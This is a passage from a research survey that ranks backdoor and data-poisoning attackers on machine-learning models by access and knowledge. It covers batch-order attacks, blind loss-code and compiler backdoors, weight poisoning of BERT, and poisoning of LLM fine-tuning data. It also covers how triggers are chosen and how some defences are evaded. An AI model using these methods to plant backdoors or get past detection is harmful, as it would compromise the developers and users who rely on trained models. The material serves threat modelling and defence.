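| Attack | Needs to know the dataset | Needs to know the model | Tailored to one model | Changes the dataset | Adds data | Adds perturbations |
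|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch reordering | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Batch reshuffling | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Batch replacement | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Adversarial initialisation | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| BadNets | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Dynamic triggers | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Poisoned Frogs | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

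The batch attacks require only control of the batches, which BadNets doesn't need, and the table has no column for it. A ranking by number of requirements would therefore suggest that the batch attacks need nothing and that anyone can carry them out. With that column added, neither set of requirements includes the other. Shumailov and colleagues describe their threat model as one of the strongest in the literature.

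Poisoned data gave a higher success rate in this experiment, but the batch controller and the data contributor are still incomparable, because each can be stopped by a defence that fails against the other. A victim who uses only trusted images, or who inspects every image and label, can keep out a data contributor but would not detect a batch controller, who uses only genuine images. A victim who can prove that the batches came from a sound source of randomness, as Shumailov and colleagues recommend, stops the batch controller but not the data contributor, whose attack works with ordinary random batches.

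### Writing the loss code blind

The loss-code attack that Gao and colleagues describe comes from *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020). The attacker, perhaps a contributor to an open-source library, can't see the training data or the finished model. They know the task, the likely architectures and the general kind of data, but not the settings of the training run. When the attacker's code runs on the victim's machine, it can read the current batch and the model and compute gradients, but it can't update the weights because a different part of the software does that.

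For each batch, the code gives its triggered inputs the attacker's labels and computes

blind loss = α₀ × (loss on the normal task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor task) + α₂ × (loss for evading a defence)

The last term is optional. An attacker who runs the training can try several values of α and keep the ones that work best. A blind attacker never sees the results, and badly chosen values could stop the model from learning either the backdoor or its normal task, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have the code choose them during training. The code computes a separate gradient for each loss, then picks the non-negative weights α, adding up to 1, that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Unless that gradient is zero, a small enough step against it reduces all the losses at once.

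In one experiment, a model that reads two-digit numbers was given two backdoors, with one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. Setting the loss weights automatically gave 96.0% accuracy on the normal task and about 95% on both backdoors. Giving each loss a fixed weight of a third gave 94.5% on the normal task, 94.0% on multiplication and 93.1% on addition. An attacker who could neither tune the weights nor set them automatically would therefore have lost only about one to two percentage points of accuracy in this experiment.

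The attack also worked on ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. A classifier trained from scratch reached 65.3% accuracy with or without the backdoor. With the backdoor, it labeled 99% of images containing a nine-pixel pattern as hens.

The paper also describes a defence that works better against a data contributor than against this attacker. Gradient shaping limits how much any one example can affect an update and adds random noise, which can suppress poisoned examples because they are rare. With settings strong enough to counter an attacker who had poisoned 1% of the data, the blind attack still succeeded 99% of the time, because the altered code adds the backdoor loss to every batch. The difference between the two attackers would be smaller if the data contributor could supply much more than 1%.

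Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose a second defence, which compares the steps in every update's calculation with a signed, trusted record. Computing the extra losses adds steps, so the comparison can reveal an attack in the loss code. They built a prototype and know of no efficient way for someone who controls only the loss code to evade it. Poisoned data don't change the steps, so this check can't detect a data contributor. Careful code review can also catch an attack in the loss code but not poisoned data.

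Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this blind attacker weaker than one who controls the training. Yet they call some of their backdoors strictly more powerful than earlier ones. There is no contradiction, since a trainer could use the same loss. Their comparison of attacks includes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with:

| | Adversarial example for one input | Universal adversarial example | Data poisoning | Trojaning (changing the model) | Blind code poisoning |
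|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | queries to the model, or none if any wrong answer will do | queries to the model | change data | change model | change code |
| Attack modifies the model | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Access to inputs at use | required | required | required | required | optional |
| Small pattern that works on any input | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Complex behaviour | limited | no | no | no | yes |
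| Known defences | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The entries describe the attacks published at the time, not limits on what the attackers can do. A trainer can make a model do complex things too. The "no" for known defences excludes the defence that the paper itself proposes. Someone who poisons data could also choose a trigger that occurs in ordinary inputs, so they might not need access to inputs either. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite a poisoning attack by Jagielski and colleagues that does roughly this.

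### Where a victim could find each backdoor

*ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) maps the whole pipeline, from collecting data to running the model. Letters from A to X mark places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, and numbers from 1 to 24 mark places where a defender could look for one. In the paper's own attack, the compiler, which translates a finished model into machine code, adds a trigger detector during the translation.

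Their descriptions of the points suggest the following places for some of the attackers discussed so far:

| Attacker | Where the backdoor enters | First place it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | A: the original data | 1: the data as collected |
| Batch controller | F: sampling the training data into batches | 7: the data after sampling |
| Someone who chooses the starting weights | M: the initial weights | 14: the initial weights |
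| Author of the loss code | O: the training itself | 16: the weights after training |
| Compiler author | I: optimising and translating the model | 10: the compiler's source code |
| Someone who controls the operating system | W: the operating system | 22: the operating system |
| Someone who sends inputs | X: the inputs | 23: the inputs |

A defender who examines every training image at point 1 can still miss all the attackers in the table except the data contributor. The map also has no separate point for inspecting the loss code, where a reviewer would most easily find the blind attack.

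A backdoor usually leaves traces at later stages of the pipeline too. Poisoned data can change the weights in ways that Tajalli and colleagues could measure, so a victim who missed the poison might still find the backdoor in the model. Clifford and colleagues claim that some backdoors, including their own, which is inserted during compilation, can be reliably detected only at the stage where they were inserted. Before compilation, the data, architecture and weights are all clean. After compilation, a defender who only sends inputs to the model would have to guess the trigger. Their image trigger has 300 yes-or-no parts, and their text trigger is a certain spacing of a repeated word such as "and" that never occurs in Wikipedia.

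The defender could also read the machine code. Clifford and colleagues did this for a compiled language model and found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a function of about 12,000, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. They could find the additions because they knew the precise attack, and they judge that detection is generally infeasible without that knowledge.

They base their claim on known defences and don't prove it. They suggest one check that needs no access to the compiler. The victim runs the model twice, once with a little noise added to the input, and treats a large difference between the answers as suspicious. This roughly doubles the computation, and they expect that a better trigger could survive the noise, though they didn't build one. One of the attacks they review is also an exception to the claim. Ma and colleagues made a backdoor that stays dormant in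 the full-precision weights and becomes active when the victim compresses them, so testing the compressed model might reveal a backdoor that testing the original wouldn't.

The compiler matters for the ranking because even a trainer doesn't control it. Suppose one victim downloads a model and compiles it with trusted software, while another trains a model in-house and compiles it with a tampered compiler. A malicious trainer could attack only the first victim, and a malicious compiler author could attack only the second. The trainer's backdoor would also reach anyone else using the same weights, whatever compiler they use.

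### Getting the trigger to the model

Access to the training doesn't give anyone the ability to present the trigger. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, treat planting a backdoor and triggering it as separate requirements. They list the assets in an AI system, such as datasets, weights and inputs, and the least power over each that an attack needs. For a backdoor attack, the list is:

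- **Training dataset:** *contribute*, which means adding data without being able to read or change the rest.
- **Inference inputs:** *make limited changes*, which here means adding the trigger to an input and leaving it otherwise unchanged.

A backdoor attacker of this kind needs to be able both to poison the training data and to submit inputs to the trained model. For example, suppose an image classifier blocks extremist advertisements. The attacker adds a faint pattern to harmless training images, so that the classifier learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a harmless advertisement. They then add the same pattern to an extremist advertisement to get it past the classifier. If the attacker isn't allowed to buy advertising space, or can't afford it, the backdoor is useless to them.

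The dataset requirement is a minimum. An attacker could also alter images in a dataset that they publish, break into the victim's storage, or tamper with the library that modifies images just before training. An attacker who uses the library doesn't need to hide the changes to the images well, because victims rarely save or review the modified copies.

*Threat Modeling for AI* also charts which powers over an asset imply others. An attacker who can make any change can also read everything, but one who can make only limited changes is guaranteed to read only part of the asset. An attacker who can read everything may be unable to change anything. The chart lists these powers from strongest to weakest, but two of its high entries, full reading and limited changes, don't imply each other even when the asset is the same.

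The dataset requirement doesn't fit every backdoor, since neither the attacker who controls the batches nor the one who writes the compiler contributes any data. Every backdoor attacker does need a way to get the rule into the model that the victim runs, and an input that activates it.

Whether an attacker who publishes a backdoored model can trigger it depends on how the victim deploys it. In *BadReasoner* (Yi, Fei and colleagues, 2025), the attacker releases a reasoning model that wastes computing power when its input contains a certain word. The attacker controls the weights completely but not the system where the victim runs the model, so they have to send queries to the victim's service. Anyone can query a public chatbot, but the attacker has no obvious way to send queries to a model that a company uses only on internal documents.

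Whoever sends the query can also control the strength of the effect by repeating the trigger word. On a set of mathematics problems, one backdoored model averaged 704 reasoning tokens when the word appeared once and 859 when it appeared twice. A model fine-tuned on clean data averaged 237 and 266, respectively.

An attacker can avoid having to deliver the trigger by choosing one that other people will supply. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, so that it rated as positive any review containing the name Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. The backdoor worked 98% of the time, and the model's accuracy on the test reviews stayed at 91%. Ordinary reviewers activate this backdoor without knowing it. However, the attacker can't control when that happens, and a common trigger is more likely to turn up in the victim's tests. This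 approach works for someone who wants better reviews for a certain director, but not for someone who wants to get through a particular door at a particular time.

An attacker who controls training usually has an advantage over one who only contributes data, but this can reverse when someone must present the trigger in person. In Chen and colleagues' face-recognition scenario, an outsider who poisons some photos can put on the trigger glasses and walk up to the camera. A cloud company on another continent might have full control over training the same system, which gives it more ways to plant a backdoor. But if it has nobody to send, it can't use a backdoor that has to be triggered in person.

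### Which attackers contain which

The next table defines each attacker by a position in the pipeline, and one person may hold several positions. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists the ways people gain the ability to alter a model, including compromised suppliers, insiders, stolen credentials and tampered build processes. An insider with broad access could be both a trainer and a compiler author. Each row compares two attackers who have the same victim and, unless noted otherwise, the same ability to present the trigger.

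| Pair | Relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer and data contributor | trainer contains | The trainer can add the same examples. |
| Trainer and batch controller | trainer contains | The trainer can choose every batch. |
| Trainer and loss-code author | trainer contains | The trainer can run the same code and can also see the data and the model. |
| Trainer and someone who edits the weights straight after training | trainer contains | The trainer can make the same edits before handing over the model. |
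| Data contributor and batch controller | incomparable | Checking the data stops only the contributor, and verified random sampling stops only the batch controller. |
| Data contributor and loss-code author | incomparable | Gradient shaping can stop a small contributor but not the code author, and checking the steps of the calculation does the reverse. |
| Batch controller and loss-code author | incomparable | Verified random sampling stops only the batch controller, and code review stops only the code author. |
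| Trainer and compiler author | incomparable | The trainer can't touch the compiler, and the compiler author can't affect copies of the weights that other software compiles. |
| Model publisher and contributor to the victim's fine-tuning data | incomparable | The publisher can't touch the data that the victim adds later, and the contributor can't touch the original model. |
| Trainer who can't send inputs and data contributor who can | incomparable | The trainer has more ways to plant a backdoor, but only the contributor can present the trigger. |

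A trainer with full control still ranks above most attackers who have a single power. The data contributor, the batch controller and the loss-code author can't be ranked against one another, but the trainer can do anything they can, as long as they interfere with the same training run. The exceptions are attackers who act on a different stage, such as compilation or the victim's own fine-tuning, and attackers who can present a trigger when the trainer can't.

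## What the attacker knows about the victim's model

The containment argument requires the attacker with more access to know at least as much as the one with less. But an attacker can have a lot of access and little knowledge, or the reverse. This requirement is easy to overlook because access and knowledge often occur together. For example, someone who runs the training can usually see the data, the code and the weights.

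Suppose a company fine-tunes a public language model, training it further on examples of the company's own task. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get such examples from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. A contractor can download the public model and learn its exact architecture and starting weights, but can change only the examples they write. The model's publisher chose those weights but may know nothing about the examples, which partly determine whether a backdoor planted in the weights survives fine-tuning.

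The attacker in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* can rewrite the victim's whole training set but knows neither the architecture nor the loss. Similarly, the batch-ordering attacker who works with a surrogate model chooses every batch but never sees the victim's weights.

### White, grey and black boxes

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning attacks, treat knowledge and capability as separate parts of a threat model. Capability covers which part of the learning process the attacker can influence and how far they can alter the data. Knowledge has three components:

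- the clean training data
- the model, including its trained parameters (the weights), its initial weights, the training algorithm and settings such as the learning rate
- the test data, meaning the inputs that the attacker wants the model to get wrong

If the victim fine-tunes a downloaded model, the first two components are the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuning algorithm, so the model's publisher may know neither, even with full knowledge of the original training. The third component matters most for attacks that aim to change the model's answer on one particular input. These attacks usually fail on other inputs, even ones from the same class. Backdoor attackers often don't need this knowledge because they can add the trigger to any input they like.

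*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) divides the attacker's knowledge more finely, into training data, features, learning algorithm and parameters. Features are the properties of an input that the model reads, such as the pixels of an image or the permissions an app requests. An image classifier's features are obvious, but a company that sells malware detectors may keep some of its features secret.

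A white-box attacker knows all the components, and a black-box attacker, in the strict sense, knows none. A grey-box attacker falls in between and might know the architecture or some of the training data, according to *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025). Researchers use these labels inconsistently. Cinà and colleagues classify an attacker who collects a similar dataset and trains a substitute model as black-box, but *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020), on poisoning linear regression, calls an attacker with a similar dataset grey-box. The paper notes in a footnote that there are many types of grey-box attack.

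The three labels look like a ladder, but the components behind them form only a partial order. The table shows what four attackers would typically know about a victim's training run:

| Attacker | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor who writes fine-tuning examples for a public model | own examples | yes | architecture only | starting weights |
| Publisher of that model | none | yes | architecture only | starting weights |
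| Supplier of a complete image dataset | all | yes | no | no |
| Company that runs the training for the victim | all | yes | yes | yes |

The contractor knows at least as much as the publisher in every column, but only the publisher can change the starting weights. The contractor and the dataset supplier are both grey-box attackers, and each knows something the other doesn't.

### The FAIL model

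The most detailed early attempt to measure what each kind of knowledge is worth comes from Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*. They were dissatisfied with the white-box and black-box labels because real systems mix public and secret parts. A commercial malware detector might have a well-known architecture, private training data, and some features that outsiders can work out and others that they can't. Their FAIL model describes an attacker along four dimensions:

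- **Features:** the subset of the model's features that the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** the learning algorithm that the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's.
- **Instances:** the labelled training examples that the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** the subset of features that the attacker can modify.

Features, Algorithm and Instances describe knowledge, while Leverage is a kind of access. An attacker may know that a detector reads an app's reputation score but be unable to change it. Hong and colleagues' list covers only knowledge, so it leaves out leverage. It also counts the parameters separately from the algorithm.

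An attacker with incomplete knowledge can train a surrogate model, as the batch-ordering attacker did, using whatever features, algorithm and instances they have. They design an attack that works on the surrogate and hope that it transfers to the victim's model. According to Cinà and colleagues, most black-box poisoning attacks work this way. Each gap in the attacker's knowledge makes the surrogate a worse copy, so the attack may fail on the victim's model, and the attacker may misjudge whether it will succeed.

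### What hiding information did to two attacks

Suciu and colleagues tested two kinds of attack, neither of which plants a triggered backdoor. The first was an existing evasion attack, which leaves training untouched and changes pixels in an image of a handwritten digit until the trained model misreads it.

The second was StingRay, their own targeted poisoning attack. It makes the victim's model misclassify one chosen input, the target, which the attacker doesn't alter. The attacker can't control the labels of the poisoned examples. The attack has four steps:

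1. The attacker picks a training example that resembles the target but belongs to the class that they want the model to assign to it.
2. They alter some of its features to make it more like the target, keeping the changes small enough that whoever labels it will still give it the original class.
3. They discard the example if it would noticeably harm the model's performance on other inputs. (Suciu and colleagues left out this step when they compared levels of knowledge.)
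4. They repeat this until their surrogate misclassifies the target or they run out of budget.

They tried StingRay with 100 targets on CIFAR-10 photos and with 1,717 attacks on an Android malware detector. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the attacker's surrogate, and the second is the percentage of all attempts that would succeed on the victim's model. Where a row gives several percentages, they are for the digits, photos and apps, in that order.

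| Attacker's limitation | Evasion, digits | StingRay, photos | StingRay, Android apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (white-box) | 80 / 80 | 78 / 74 | 50 / 50 |
| Knows 32%, 39% or 20% of the features | 67 / 3 | 87 / 67 | 79 / 5 |
| Knows 62%, 66% or 60% of the features | 86 / 7 | 84 / 74 | 77 / 13 |
| Uses a network with fewer layers, or another training algorithm (apps) | 99 / 10 | 83 / 68 | 42 / 42 |
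| Uses a narrower network, or doesn't know the settings (apps) | 82 / 20 | 75 / 72 | 38 / 48 |
| Has 70%, 70% or 10% of the training data | 93 / 18 | 73 / 76 | 69 / 27 |
| Can change only 18%, 25% or about 40% of the features | 80 / 4 | 80 / 72 | 32 / 32 |

The 32% for digits appears to be the share of features that the attacker still saw, although the paper describes it as the share lost. The experiment removed a six-pixel frame from a 28 × 28 image, which leaves 256 of 784 pixels, or about 33%.

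The evasion attack depended heavily on knowledge. An attacker with a third of the pixels would have expected 67% success but got 3%. A surrogate with the right features and 70% of the right training data reached only 18%. Earlier work on the same attack reported rates above 80% with surrogates. Suciu and colleagues attribute the difference to how the earlier researchers generated extra training data, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the victim's model.

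StingRay's success on photos hardly depended on what the attacker knew. Hiding the outer 61% of the pixels reduced it from 74% to 67%, probably because the edges of a photo contain little that identifies the object. Keeping the architecture secret didn't help the victim much either. On Android apps, hiding features was very effective. An attacker who knew 20% of them succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 50% with full knowledge. So how much a fact helps the attacker depends on the attack and the victim, and no single ranking of the three kinds of knowledge fits all three columns.

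An attacker with a poor surrogate also can't tell which attacks are worth launching. On apps, the attacker with 20% of the features would have launched the 79% of attacks that seemed to work on the surrogate, but only 3% of all attempts would have also succeeded against the victim. A trainer avoids this problem because they can test the finished model before handing it over.

Some results seem to contradict the containment argument, probably because the attack recipe made poor use of the stronger attacker's extra options. On photos, an attacker with 70% of the training data did slightly better than one with all of it (76% against 74%), and an attacker who could change 75% of the pixels did better than one who could change them all (79% against 74%). Suciu and colleagues conclude that success may not rise steadily with knowledge, but the white-box attacker could match both results by throwing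 away 30% of the data or leaving the outer pixels alone. Chance could also explain gaps this small, since each figure comes from 100 targets and the software's randomness alone made the white-box attacker's surrogate differ from the victim's model.

### Malware detectors with a backdoor

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) varied what the attacker knew in a true backdoor attack in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. Security companies train their detectors on files from public platforms, where anyone can submit a file and antivirus programs label it. The attacker submits harmless programs that contain a trigger, and the detector learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attacker later puts the same trigger into malware.

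The trigger is a set of features with chosen values, such as a certain file size and number of sections. The attacker chooses them using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature pushed a model towards a particular answer. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's model to analyse can run SHAP on a surrogate, or estimate the SHAP values by sending many queries to the real model.

The main experiments used 600,000 labelled Windows programs with 2,351 features each. The victims included LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network. The table shows the results for LightGBM when 1% of the training set was poisoned. The attack success rate counts only malware that a clean detector had caught.

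| Attacker's limitation | Features in the trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | over 97% |
| Doesn't know the model, uses the neural network as a surrogate | 16 | about 82% |
| Can change only 17 of the features | up to 17 | about 44% |
| The same, and uses a surrogate | up to 17 | about 45% |
| The same, but sends queries to the real model instead | up to 17 | about 55% |
| The same, with a surrogate, 20% of the data and a stealthier recipe | up to 17 | about 11% |

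In a separate test, an attacker who had 20% of the training data and the right model architecture came within about 4 percentage points of one who had all the data.

Limiting which features the attacker could change reduced success much more than withholding the model did. Severi and colleagues imposed this limit because a real attacker has to edit a working program. Many features are hashed, meaning the detector scrambles the original information into a small set of numbers, and it is hard to edit a program to produce a chosen number. Others depend on one another. After removing both kinds, the researchers had 17 features that their editing tool could set freely.

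The differences among the attackers with 17 features are hard to interpret. Severi and colleagues judge the attacker who could only send queries slightly weaker than one who could inspect the model. But the 44% for an attacker who could inspect it is lower than the 55%, and comes from their tests of defences. The variation between experiments seems to be at least as large as the effect of knowing the model. The last row differs in recipe as well as knowledge. Most of the drop comes from the recipe, because the stealthier recipe achieved only 17% even with full knowledge. With 4% of the data poisoned, the attacker in the last row succeeded about 40% of the time.

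All these attackers knew which features the detector uses, and Severi and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. Their test on Android apps shows how much this knowledge helps. They used the same dataset and type of detector as Suciu and colleagues, with about 545,000 features. Their attacker didn't know the model, trained a surrogate on only 991 features, and could change only an app's list of permissions and hardware components. With 2% of the data poisoned, 57% of the triggered malware evaded detection. Suciu and colleagues' attacker also saw a fraction of the features but almost always failed.

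One likely reason for the difference is that Severi and colleagues' attacker could choose the 991 most useful features from the full list. The other is that a backdoor attacker uses a trigger. A targeted attacker has to predict how the victim's model will treat an input they can't alter. A backdoor attacker puts the same trigger into the training data and the later input, so they may only need to choose one that the model reads and can learn. If so, the results on StingRay and evasion overstate how much knowledge a backdoor attacker needs.

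### When knowing the defence changes the best plan

Severi and colleagues' tests of defences also show how an attacker with more access could do worse than one who knows more. One defence, called an isolation forest, looks for training examples that differ from the rest and removes them. Against LightGBM, the attacker with 17 features could use a strong recipe with unusual combinations of values, or a stealthier recipe that copies combinations common in harmless software. The attack success rates with 1% of the data poisoned were:

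| Recipe | No defence | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 44.2% | 0.8% |
| Stealthy | 16.8% | 16.3% |

The isolation forest removed all 6,000 poisoned files made with the strong recipe, and only 204 of those made with the stealthy one.

Suppose the victim is equally likely to use the isolation forest or no defence. An attacker who knows which it is can choose the better recipe each time and succeeds 30.3% of the time, the mean of 44.2% and 16.3%. An attacker who doesn't know has to commit to one recipe and would choose the strong one, which averages 22.5%, over the stealthy one, which averages 16.6%.

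Suppose the uninformed attacker gets extra access that makes a third recipe possible, and that this recipe works 25% of the time whatever the victim does. They would use it, but would still succeed less often than the informed attacker, who succeeds 30.3% of the time, even though they have every option the informed attacker has and one more. In practice an attacker might hedge by submitting some files of each kind, which would reduce the advantage of knowing the defence.

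### Poisoned weights and unknown fine-tuning data

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), the attacker publishes a poisoned version of BERT, a language model that researchers commonly used as a starting point. The victim downloads it and fine-tunes it to classify text. The attacker wants the fine-tuned model to put any text in a chosen class once a rare trigger string, such as "cf", is inserted. The attacker controls every starting weight but doesn't know the victim's learning rate or other settings. Kurita and colleagues compared an attacker who had the victim's fine-tuning data with one who had only data for a similar task.

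The publisher needs the data because fine-tuning can undo the backdoor. Let θ be the published weights, L_P the loss on triggered inputs (low if the backdoor works) and L_FT the victim's fine-tuning loss. The publisher wants the weights that make L_P as low as possible *after* fine-tuning. The first step of fine-tuning is an ordinary gradient update. If the learning rate η is small, it changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

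−η ∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ)

The dot product of the two gradients is positive if they point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposing directions. If it is negative, the victim's first step raises the backdoor's loss and weakens the backdoor. The publisher therefore trains the weights to minimise

L_P(θ) + λ max(0, −∇L_P(θ) · ∇L_FT(θ))

The second term penalises weights at which fine-tuning would work against the backdoor, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Computing ∇L_FT requires the victim's data, but a publisher without them can substitute the gradient on a similar dataset. Before this training, the publisher replaces the model's internal representation of each trigger string with the average representation of ten words that suggest the target class, such as "great" for a positive rating.

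The next table gives the full method's results as percentages. The clean score is accuracy for sentiment and, for the other tasks, macro F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes. In the last column, the victim fine-tuned with a learning rate 2.5 times as high and batches a quarter of the size.

| Victim's task | Data the publisher had | Attack success rate | Clean score | Clean score without an attack | Success rate, faster fine-tuning |
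|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | the victim's | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 63.1 |
| Sentiment | IMDb reviews | 100 | 92.2 | 92.9 | 52.8 |
| Sentiment | Yelp reviews | 100 | 92.3 | 92.9 | 50.0 |
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | 100 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 55.8 |
| Toxic comments | the victim's | 100 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 100 |
| Toxic comments | Jigsaw comments | 96.7 | 80.7 | 80.2 | 81.7 |
| Toxic comments | Twitter posts | 100 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 91.3 |
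| Spam | the victim's | 57.8 | 98.8 | 99.0 | not tested |
| Spam | Ling-Spam emails | 60.5 | 68.8 | 99.0 | not tested |

For sentiment and toxic comments, a similar dataset worked almost as well as the victim's own under the standard settings. Simply training on poisoned data was less robust. On sentiment, it reached 100% with the victim's data and with the Yelp and Amazon reviews, but only 14.5% with IMDb reviews. So a more careful attack can partly make up for missing knowledge.

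The success rate alone can be misleading. In the spam results, the publisher with the wrong emails had a slightly higher success rate, but the finished filter's clean score fell from 99.0 to 68.8, so a victim who tested it on ordinary emails would probably reject it. The publisher with the right emails kept the clean score almost unchanged.

Faster fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, especially when the publisher didn't have the victim's data. On sentiment, the success rate was 63.1% with the victim's data and 50.0% to 55.8% without it. Kurita and colleagues also tried poisoning the weights using the victim's learning rate and batch size, but this didn't help. Although the victim's settings affected the attack a great deal, knowing them in advance gave the attacker no advantage, at least with this method.

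These experiments used small models and three classification tasks, but language models now do much more than classify text. The experiments also tested only one method of choosing the weights. Better methods could further reduce what an attacker loses by not knowing the victim's data, or could use that data more fully and so increase the benefit of knowing it.

### Poisoning language models without seeing them

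Recent attacks on large language models often assume that the attacker knows very little. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker supplies a small part of a fine-tuning dataset, and the trigger is an emotional writing style. The attacker can't change the architecture, the settings or the training process, and has no access to inputs once the model is in use. The attack worked on several model architectures with standard training settings. The paper makes no claim about extreme settings, such as very few training steps or a learning rate high enough to break training.

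The attacker in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) also has no access to the model, but supplies 3% of its instruction-tuning examples, inserting trigger phrases and changing the labels. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), the poisoned examples contain no harmful text, only a word of agreement such as "Sure" as the response, yet the fine-tuned model can write harmful text. The paper reports that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, both for models with public weights and for those available only through a company's service.

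Attackers on language models may need less knowledge because the input is text, so there are no secret features to guess, and because none of these attacks requires computing gradients on the victim's model. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues also found, an outsider can decide how many to supply without knowing how much other data the victim has.

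These studies show that an uninformed attacker can succeed, but they don't measure how much the same attacker would gain from more information. The gain might be very small when a blind attack already works almost every time, as with Souly and colleagues' simple backdoors, and may be larger for harder goals. Even for a simple backdoor, knowing how the victim filters the data could matter, since a poisoned document has no effect if a filter removes it before training.

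### Does access bring knowledge with it?

Attackers with high access and low knowledge may be unusual. Someone who runs the training normally has the data, the algorithm and the weights, and so ranks above a data contributor in both access and knowledge. Access also lets attackers gain knowledge. An attacker who can query a model can learn which features matter, as Severi and colleagues' query-only attacker did, and one who controls a large dataset can train a surrogate on it. If access and knowledge always rose together, the hierarchy would still hold.

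The objection to the containment argument is also weaker when details of the victim's model are public. Many victims fine-tune models with public architectures on public datasets, so attackers at every level may know the same facts. The condition on knowledge then holds without anyone needing special access. Kurita and colleagues consider it poor practice for a victim to rely on secrecy at all.

But the correlation is weaker after the attacker hands over the model or data. A cloud company that trains a model may not know how the victim will test it, while a data contributor who works for the victim may know exactly. In the opening example, the contractor knows the starting weights as well as the publisher does, and also knows at least some of the data that will change them. The publisher can still reach far more victims, and may do nearly as well with a similar dataset as with the real one.

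## Which implants survive retraining and fine-tuning

The containment argument's first condition is that the larger set of actions contains the smaller one. Most comparisons so far have concerned a single model, but victims replace their models, and an attacker who controlled the old one may have no access to the next. Suppose one attacker edits a finished model's weights and another adds files to its training data. The first has more direct control over that model. If the victim then trains a new model from scratch on the same data, the new model will lack the edits, but its training data will still include the files.

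### Where the backdoor is and what the victim does next

An attacker can leave a backdoor in the dataset, the weights or the architecture. The table shows what usually happens to it when the victim takes one of four steps. In the three retraining columns, the victim starts from random weights.

| Where the backdoor is | Victim fine-tunes the old model on clean data | Victim retrains on the same data | Victim retrains on the same data with a new architecture | Victim retrains on new, clean data with the same architecture |
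|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | often survives, depending on the attacker's goal | comes back | usually comes back | lost |
| Weights | fades, unless the attacker designed it to last | lost | lost | lost |
| Architecture | survives | survives | lost | survives |

A poisoned dataset implants the backdoor again in every model trained on it. Changing the architecture helps the victim mainly if the attacker tailored the poison to one model. Retraining from scratch on new data removes the backdoor, unless the data come from the same poisoned source. Fine-tuning instead starts from weights that already contain the backdoor, which clean examples may partly overwrite.

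A backdoor in the weights disappears when the victim discards them, though it may carry over if the victim uses the old model to write training examples for the new one. A backdoor in the architecture can survive any change to the weights or data, but not a change of architecture.

In every column, a backdoor in the architecture survives at least as well as one in the weights. Neither the architecture nor the dataset ranks above the other, because a backdoor in the architecture survives a change of dataset, and one planted through poisoned data survives a change of architecture.

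Papers sometimes obscure this distinction. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts weight-based backdoors, which retraining can remove, with architectural ones, which persist. Researchers often count BadNets as weight-based, although it starts with poisoned data. In the experiments described next, the backdoor disappeared when the victim retrained on clean data. A victim who reused the poisoned data would presumably reintroduce it.

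### Weights under fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean examples weakens a backdoor only as a side effect, because none of the examples contains the trigger.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared what happened to three backdoors in a classifier of German traffic signs when the victim fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The BadNets backdoor faded slowly. A handcrafted backdoor, made by editing the weights of a finished model, disappeared after one pass through the new data, while a backdoor in the architecture remained. The attacker with the most direct control over the weights had the shortest-lived backdoor, perhaps because fine-tuning easily disturbs a few exact edits.

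Fine-tuning doesn't always remove weight backdoors, though. According to the survey of architectural backdoors, Gu and colleagues found that a trigger in a traffic-sign classifier still worked after fine-tuning on a new task.

A publisher can also design the weights so that the backdoor lasts, as Kurita and colleagues did by penalizing fine-tuning steps that would harm it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) extends this work to several rounds of updates, which weaken simple backdoors. Its method, P-Trojan, aligns the gradients of the poisoned and clean tasks on the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, so that an update that improves a clean task is less likely to suppress the backdoor. On Qwen2.5 and LLaMA3 models, P-Trojan achieved over 99% persistence across various sequences of tasks.

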